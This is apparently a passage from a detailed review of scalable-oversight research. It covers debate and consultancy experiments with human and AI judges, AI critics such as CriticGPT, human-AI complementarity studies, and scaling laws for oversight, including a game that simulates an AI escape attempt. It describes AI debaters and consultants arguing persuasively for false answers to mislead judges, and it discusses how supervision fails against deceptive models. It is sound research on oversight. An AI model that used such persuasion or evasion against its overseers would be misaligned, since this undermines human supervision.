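AI debaters did much better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the 2024 study by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues. The team had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21. To avoid using the answer key, they selected judges based on their explanations and their agreement with one another. The human judging took more than 1,000 hours.

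Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges did worse in all three conditions, at 76%, 54% and 48%.

In their abstract, Khan and colleagues compare the 88% with the 60%, but this 28-point gap overstates the benefit of debate because the judges who scored 60% knew nothing about the story. Judges reached 78% with an adviser who lied half the time, so adding an opponent raised accuracy by ten points, the same margin as with the university debaters. In the experiments with AI judges, a model that had read the story answered 92.5% of questions correctly on its own, so a person who asked it and believed the answer would probably have done better than the judges who watched debates. Khan and colleagues could fairly reply that debate is meant for models that nobody can trust in this way.

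The study's title refers to a separate finding that as debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy. This supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because greater skill helped the honest side more. However, the judge in that tournament was GPT-4-Turbo rather than a person, and picking the best of 16 drafts puts far less pressure on a judge than training a debater on thousands of verdicts would.

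### Judges with beliefs of their own

The judges in these story-based experiments generally had no prior opinions for a debate to change. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judges' initial probability estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. People who supervise AI will often start with an opinion, and it may be wrong.

Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on such people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about Covid-19 and climate change. They compared judges with mainstream beliefs to sceptical judges. Carro and colleagues, whose study has a similar design, report that debate outperformed consultancy in Rahman's study, but that human judges gained less from debate there than in their own study. They suspect that familiar topics such as the pandemic give people stronger prior beliefs. Each of Rahman's participants judged more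 than one debate, so an early debate could have influenced later verdicts.

To avoid both problems, Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar developments in science and technology and gave each person only one debate or consultancy. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and kept 507 across five experiments, although the group sizes in their results add up to 493. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one of which was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Next, they read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 words per turn, and answered the specific question again.

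Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), with p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. In the consultancy experiment, where participants could question a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% (41 of 80) to 48.8% (39 of 80). Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The other three experiments tested variations.

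| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

None of these changes was statistically significant after correction. Discussion made people more confident but hardly more accurate. Combining verdicts worked better than discussion. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards, so the results only suggest what a real panel of independent judges might achieve.

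In both discussion experiments, as in the main experiment, people gave their own verdict on the debate before talking to anyone. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The combined evidence that these debates moved people towards the truth is therefore stronger than the evidence from the main experiment alone, but the gain is smaller, at ten points instead of sixteen.

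### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. They base this on comparing each group with its own starting point, but a significant gain in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

After a debate, 53 of 92 people gave the right final verdict, compared with 39 of 80 after a consultancy. Chance could easily explain this nine-point gap, because p is about 0.25 with groups of this size. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives a stronger result. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy. For that difference, p is about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests. However, the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

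Separating people by their first answer deals with the unequal start.

| First answer | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then changed to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right, then changed to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, but it rarely led people to abandon a right answer, whereas consultancy did so almost half the time. If half of each group had started with the right answer, these rates would give a final accuracy of 62% for debate and 49% for consultancy, with p just under 0.05. This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, because the calculation was made after seeing the results.

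The pattern is plausible because half the consultants were lying and nobody was there to contradict them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in conversations with a single AI model. True and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their answer. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth.

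### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, with mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models barely changed or improved slightly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

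For the small models, the order of the arguments often mattered more than their content. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had been given a false general belief, and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with the false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with the true one. Claude apparently tended to go along with a lone adviser, but used a debate to find support for what it already believed.

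Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion, because a judge in the minority often switched to the majority's answer whether or not its own was right. Seven-member panels that mixed models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion.

The title of the study contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which don't. The contrast is accurate but leaves out that the models had much less room to improve. Before reading anything, most of the commercial models were right about 85% to 93% of the time, and the people were right less than half the time. People would have been right far more often by asking one of these models than they were with debate.

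### How many verdicts a clear answer takes

The main comparisons with human judges look like this when set side by side.

| Study | Judges | Compared with | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | Same quotations, no arguments | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | Same quotations, no arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% |
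| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Consultancy | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Consultancy | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Question and answers only | 88% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 and 80 | Consultancy | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The three gaps between debate and consultancy are all about ten points. The sample-size formula used earlier shows how many verdicts it takes to establish such a gap, and it comes from the chance variation between two groups. With n independent verdicts in each group, and true accuracies of p₁ and p₂, the observed difference has a standard error of

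√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

An observed difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For 60% against 70%, this gives 353. For 60% against 65%, it is

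7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed. By the same formula, Michael and colleagues needed about 256 verdicts per group to detect a rise from 74% to 84%, but their two groups had 154 and 96. If that was the true size of the effect, they had about an even chance of a significant result. Carro and colleagues would have needed about 490 people per group to detect the gap between their final accuracies. They had calculated in advance that 200 people in total would be enough to test a different question, whether prior beliefs change the effect of a protocol, assuming a medium-sized effect.

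The formula assumes independent verdicts, and several verdicts from one person are not independent. A careless judge is careless on many questions, so the tenth verdict from that judge partly repeats what the first nine revealed. In the one-turn study, workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others. If each judge gives m verdicts, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the number of verdicts shrinks in value by a factor of

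1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 21 judges, the number Khan and colleagues kept, each give 17 verdicts under one protocol, there are 357 verdicts in total. A correlation of just 0.05 between verdicts from the same judge reduces the effective sample by a factor of 1.8, to about 198 independent verdicts. Each judge would have to give about 100 verdicts to provide the equivalent of 357 independent ones, and even an unlimited number from these judges would be equivalent to no more than 420. Recruiting more judges is much more efficient. Using the same judges for both protocols also helps, because a careless judge then lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels out when the protocols are compared.

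A rough budget shows what this would cost. The pay rate and the dropout rate for the cheaper design come from Carro and colleagues, who paid an average of £16.93 an hour for their main debate experiment and kept 507 of about 690 recruits. The other figures are guesses.

| | AI debaters, online judges | Human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Paid time per person | 20 minutes (assumed) | 2 hours (assumed) |
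| Hourly pay | £17 | £20 (assumed) |
| Recruits per usable verdict | 1.36 | 1 (assumed) |
| Platform fee | One third (assumed) | None (assumed) |
| People per session | 1 | 3 for debate, 2 for consultancy |
| Average cost per verdict | About £10 | £100 |
| Total for 60% against 70% | About £7,000 | About £71,000 |
| Total for 60% against 65% | About £30,000 | About £294,000 |

These totals cover two protocols and one verdict per judge, and exclude researchers' salaries, AI usage and the work of writing good questions. Even so, the cheaper design costs little. At £30,000, the larger version would use up roughly the $40,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Bowman's dataset project for three years, but that sum would be trivial for an AI company. Debates between people cost more, and a university group might well be able to afford only a hundred or so.

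### What a larger sample would settle

More verdicts would show whether debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is real, and whether it is closer to five points or fifteen. They would also show whether debate mainly keeps judges who are already right from switching to a wrong answer, as the counts from Carro and colleagues suggest, or also corrects more mistakes than consultancy does. If debate only preserves correct answers, its value to a supervisor depends on how often the supervisor starts out right.

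The one-turn study already had thousands of verdicts, so collecting more would not resolve the apparent conflict between the null results and the later successes. Unlike in the studies by Michael and Khan, its judges could look at the story, its writers could not answer each other, and its comparison group had quotations from both sides. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Researchers could test the last one by repeating the later experiments with an extra group of judges who see both sides' quotations but none of the arguments. If those judges reached 84% accuracy, the benefit would come from having an opponent choose some of the evidence, and the arguing would add nothing.

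A large sample can also make a misleading result look solid. With thousands of verdicts, Michael and colleagues might have shown precisely that debate between copies of GPT-4 is no better than consultancy. The finding would have been true of GPT-4 but would have revealed little about a model that can argue convincingly for wrong answers. GPT-4 did this so badly that judges hardly needed an opponent's help.

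Short debates, like hidden texts, limit what the story-based experiments can show. A liar with 100 or 150 words per turn has little space for an argument in which nobody can find the error, and the average debate between people in Michael and colleagues' study lasted fewer than three rounds. OpenAI's debaters ran into obfuscated arguments when they had hard physics problems and liars who were looking for ways to win. Repeating those conditions would need expert debaters and many hours per debate, so 353 debates would cost far more than the budget above allows.

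## Human studies of AI assistance to evaluators

A simpler form of help than debate is a single model that answers the judge's questions or comments on the work under review. As in open consultancy, nobody assigns the model a side, so the test is whether the judge and model together score higher than the model alone. In an early experiment at Anthropic, they did so by about ten percentage points. Later studies, with more people and stricter comparisons, have mostly found a smaller advantage or none.

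### Eight people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. One came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, and the other was their reading test with a five-minute limit. They hired five people for each set. The participants could chat freely with an AI assistant and restart the conversation to see whether the assistant gave the same answer twice. They answered 100 questions with its help and then 100 more without it.

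In each group, the researchers excluded one person who did very well unaided (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who need the model's help. The results therefore come from eight people.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
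| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tests. But the sample of 100 questions is small, so the pairs' scores have a standard error of up to four points, depending on how far participants found the same questions hard. The model's scores also come from the full question sets instead of the same 100. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn when to trust the model, but nobody could give that feedback to a supervisor of superhuman AI. The feedback seems to have made little difference here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

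Help from the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

For the paper *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and reanalysed them. On the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, whereas they should have produced better ones if participants had caught the model's errors by cross-examining it. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

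Recchia's team suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The transcripts don't prove this, because hard questions may simply lead to longer conversations. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person instead copies a model that is right 57.2% of the time, the score becomes

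0.43 × 100% + 0.57 × 57.2% ≈ 76%,

which is almost exactly what the pairs achieved. This assumes that the model does no better on the questions people know than on the others. If it does better on them, the strategy gains less.

The same reasoning explains why the strategy stops working as models improve. Suppose that people rely on their own knowledge for a share k of the questions and get a fraction s of those right, and that the model would have got a fraction m of them right. The pair's gain over the model is

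k × (s − m).

With k = 0.43, s = 1 and m = 0.572, the gain is 18 points. If the model gets 98% of those questions right, the gain is less than one point. If people are right only 95% of the time when they feel sure, overruling this better model will lower its score. The strategy also never catches errors on questions beyond the person's knowledge, where oversight is needed most.

Prior knowledge can't explain the gain on the reading test, because nobody knew the stories in advance. Conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy on this test. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they asked the model for quotations, or searched the story for a distinctive word from the model's answer, and then read the passage for themselves. This is real checking, but it works because the story contains the answer, which also makes debates about hidden texts easier than debates about a proof.

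### When the model knows more

Recchia's team then ran an experiment with two-option questions on topics that people would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. All participants received the interrogation tips that Bowman and colleagues had collected, and half could also read the model's arguments for each answer.

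Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. This was significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Participants who saw both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%.

According to the published counts, the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of those right. In 20 of the 72, the model had changed its mind during the conversation, so the participant didn't need to catch the error. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

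The arguments for both sides helped mainly when the model was wrong, which is when help matters most. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. They also caution that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose answers are consistent.

Seven minutes per question may have been too little in the first experiment, and participants couldn't look anything up. The second experiment removed both limits. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers received 48 questions each on the same four topics. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer.

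Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Together they spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, but as a group they did no better than someone who copied all of the model's answers. Ten other people who did the research without any AI were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers did harm, but the result makes it hard to argue that it helped.

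On average, the research also increased participants' confidence in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. It was still of some use, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several participants explained that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

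Psychologists distinguish two biases that could produce this pattern. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. A supervisor who has seen the model's answer, or can guess it, is open to both. This is likely to affect anyone asked whether a very capable model is safe, since they will probably know that the model has said it is.

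Poor guidance may also have contributed. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first of two waves, participants with the list did significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

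### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested help in which a model points out faults and a person decides whether they are real. They asked paid raters to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of articles and stories. Some raters also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. The raters who saw these criticisms found about 50% more faults than raters without help.

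Raters with help might have listed more faults only because they accepted bad criticisms from the model. To test this, the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries, record the flaw they had planted in each, and later check the raters' work. Raters with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and the writers judged a similar share of both groups' criticisms valid (71% and 73%). This is good evidence that the model helped people find real faults. It is weaker evidence that people added anything to the model's output, because they edited only 15% of the criticisms they adopted from it.

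Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often detect a flawed answer without being able to describe the flaw. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. A supervisor who relies on a model's written criticisms may therefore miss problems that the model can detect.

Two years later, members of OpenAI's Superalignment team applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review programs written by ChatGPT. In one example, a program is supposed to open only files in a certain folder. It checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's name, so the program would also open files in another folder whose name begins the same way. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check.

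To test the critics on known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then rated reviews of the altered code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. These raters saw the description of the inserted bug, so they could tell whether a review had caught it even if they would have missed it themselves.

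CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust how many passages it flagged. Flagging more caught more real bugs but produced more false alarms, and nobody knew which balance would be best for training a model.

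Contractors who received CriticGPT's review as a first draft usually kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, even when compared at the same level of thoroughness. This is one of the clearer successes for people working with a model, though the contractors helped by removing bad criticisms and rarely by finding bugs the model had missed.

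In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read both the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who saw no criticism gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had claimed to find a fault, and someone who has just read a confident criticism may be inclined to agree with it.

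OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. OpenAI also said it was starting to build similar models into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers.

### Dividing the questions between people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer could use the model's judgment on some questions and a person's on others, and get more accurate results than from either alone. Researchers call this human-AI complementarity. Rishub Jain has led or co-led three large studies of it, first at Google DeepMind and then elsewhere.

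The first study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), trained a model to check facts with a search engine and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

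They then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Seeing the model's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A pair of opposing arguments, like a one-turn debate, made no clear difference. Only showing people the web pages and quotations the model had found, without its conclusion, clearly improved accuracy. With this evidence, people were right 79% of the time when the model's hidden verdict was right (up from 71%) and 64% of the time when it was wrong (about the same as before).

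In a further round, combining the model's confident verdicts with the votes of people who had seen the evidence gave an accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in any of these studies for a team that had a strong model to beat. Part of the two-point gain over the 89.3% comparison may come from practice, because the people who saw the evidence worked later and some had taken part before. When the researchers ran both conditions at the same time, seeing the evidence raised an individual's accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Those sentences are 15% of the total, so the overall gain was only about 0.6 points.

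Practice later removed the benefit. By the third wave of experiments, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and the evidence no longer helped. People did significantly worse when they saw the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they had no help.

The gain was also hard to reproduce on other subjects. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited over 420 people and used questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and dividing the questions between people and the model by confidence raised this to 69.3%, or about four more questions out of 952. The model was nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person.

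Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's 37.7% by less than one question out of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model got right. Splitting questions into parts, as in amplification, helped with facts and reading but made no difference to spotting deception. The parts tended to be about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI system in it was being deceptive, which was what the judge needed to know.

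*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies, with 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Its tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying, are closer to actual oversight. In one kind of help, Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, offered three possible answers. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often a majority vote of three people was right. Its values for questions the model got right are inferred from the researchers' published figures.

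| Help | Model compared | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| Parts prepared by Gemini | Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

With help, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On one set of unsafe plans, they recognised the danger 90% of the time unaided and 81% or 85% with help. This is a bad result for supervision, because the model's correct answers were available without any people. The comparison isn't a true randomised experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

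Shi and colleagues are more hopeful about what a better method could achieve. Without help, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe could raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. This probably overstates the opportunity, because some of the people's correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If every question had two options, random guessing would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, or 17% of all questions, but nobody could exploit that without knowing which guesses were right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of models, data sets and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

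### What money bought and what it didn't

These results give the underinvestment explanation some support. Bowman and colleagues' ten-point gain came from eight people. Larger studies have instead found fairly consistently that people add little to a strong model and that visible verdicts mislead them. If researchers had run studies this large in 2022, the field might have spent less time encouraged by the first result.

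The larger studies were not very expensive. Base pay for the 106 freelancers came to about $89,000, and Open Philanthropy funded the work. Shi and colleagues ran their study through a mentorship programme for new researchers, with grants from two funders, and paid participants $15 for a session of about an hour. They could not afford to test both kinds of help with both models, which would have let them tell whether a difference between the two kinds of help came from the method or the model.

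More money would also have paid for the experiment that McAleese and colleagues considered ideal. People would rate one set of answers with a critic's help and another without it, and the researchers would train a model on each set of ratings and compare the two models. This would show whether the help produces better models, which is the purpose of scalable oversight, and how many false alarms are worth tolerating. The researchers considered the experiment too expensive, even at OpenAI. None of the studies described here included it, so they all rely on the assumption that more accurate ratings produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues note that this assumption could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces consistent new ones.

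The checkability explanation also fits much of this work. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing tests to find eight that were hard enough for current models and had reliable answers. Jain and colleagues checked single sentences because their accuracy was easier to establish than that of a whole response. In the CriticGPT study, raters agreed with one another less when they had no planted bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs were much worse. But planted bugs differ from the ones models produce naturally, and the programs were short, so a critic that does well in this study may do less well on a large project.

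Problems remain even when researchers have an answer key. Recchia's team had experts verify every answer, so it could measure exactly how often participants caught the model's errors. Participants had internet access and up to 20 minutes per question, or longer in the second wave if they wanted it, but they still became more confident in wrong answers that an expert could have corrected.

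## Debate studies with AI judges

Recchia's team paid its participants, but researchers who use weaker AI models as judges avoid that expense and can collect thousands of verdicts. If cost was the main reason for inconclusive results, studies with AI judges should have produced much clearer ones. They have settled a few points, such as how little debaters' replies to each other usually help. But the most important evidence has come from training models on a judge's verdicts, which is expensive even when the judge is an AI.

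### Nine tasks and four judges

Early debate experiments with AI judges relied mainly on QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long stories. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine sets.

| Kind of task | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | QuALITY; BoolQ (short articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an article that explains the answer |
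| No hidden text | MMLU (exam questions); GSM8K (mathematics); PrOntoQA (logic); TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers); GPQA without the article |
| Images that everyone can see | MMMU (college-level questions) |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. In debates, it wrote four versions of each argument and chose the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

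Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three kinds of task. When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma also did better with a debate than alone. On the five sets without a hidden text, whether judges did better with a debate than alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
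| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the middle two judges. Even if we count only those two, GPT-3.5's result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for making two comparisons. The five sets contain 640 questions in total, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of two or three percentage points.

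Kenton and colleagues also varied the set-up. Showing the judge worked examples made no significant difference, nor did letting one debater see the other's latest argument before replying. Asking the judge to reason step by step either had no effect or made it less accurate, perhaps because it then ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Picking the best of four arguments didn't improve verdicts either. They call this result mildly negative for debate as a training method, because picking persuasive arguments is an easier substitute for training a model to produce them.

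In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it believes and the other must oppose it. Judges were much better at rejecting the first debater's wrong answers in this setup than in open consultancy, where nobody opposes the adviser. But they also rejected more right answers, and overall accuracy was usually no higher.

Suppose that the model is right 84% of the time, and that adding an opponent helps the judge catch 20 percentage points more of its errors but also makes the judge reject 5 points more of its correct answers. Accuracy changes by

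0.16 × 20 − 0.84 × 5 = −1 point.

The score falls even though the judge has become much better at supervision. A developer might still prefer this judge because, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### What untrained debaters can show

Critics of the 2024 study questioned its relevance to supervising a dangerous model. Gemini 1.5 Pro wasn't trying to deceive the judge, so a weak judge could do well by believing whatever answer Gemini would give if asked directly. That strategy would fail completely with a deceptive model, which is when the judge matters most. Kenton replied that a judge should in theory be able to do better than blindly trusting even an honest model, since honest models make mistakes, but he accepted that the results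 on this were mixed.

Critics also objected that debate uses several times as much computation as asking a question directly. This matters less if debate is a training method, because the trained model can later answer without a debate. The more serious limitation is that Kenton and colleagues did not train any models. They thought it sensible to look for promising tasks and fair comparisons first. They also suspected that their judges were poorly prepared, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge arguments between other models.

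### As the gap widens

Supervision has to keep working as the supervised model improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly it fails. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then had models play four games in which a supervisor tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model a separate rating for each role.

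The researchers used these ratings to estimate how often a chain of supervision would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check must succeed, so the probabilities are multiplied. With a 400-point gap between the first and last models, and the number of steps chosen to maximize success, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate. It was 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10.0% for spotting malicious code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. All four rates fall as the gap grows.

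Debate's lead comes mostly from the rules of the games. A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a supervisor acting at random almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this. Their estimated success rate for debate levels off at about 50% as the gap widens, and at a gap of 400 points it was barely better than chance.

The researchers also extrapolated these estimates from models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, by assuming that the trends would continue in a straight line beyond that range. The debates covered 20 questions from each of four sets. With 13 models in each role, each set would yield 3,380 verdicts if every pairing debated every question once, but those verdicts would all concern the same 20 questions.

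The trends are more encouraging than the 51.7%. On three of the four question sets, better judges were right more often, while better debaters were no more likely to mislead them. If that continued, a developer could improve supervision by improving the judge. But stronger debaters didn't help the judge either, and Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on them doing so. Kenton's team had found a small benefit from stronger debaters in 2024, mainly when the text was hidden.

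### The first training experiments

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported an early attempt to train models for debate in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. Two copies of Claude 2 argued for opposite answers to QuALITY questions, without seeing each other's arguments, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose between them. The winning copy received a reward that depended on the judge's confidence, and the losing copy received an equal penalty. The judge was trained too, using the correct answers.

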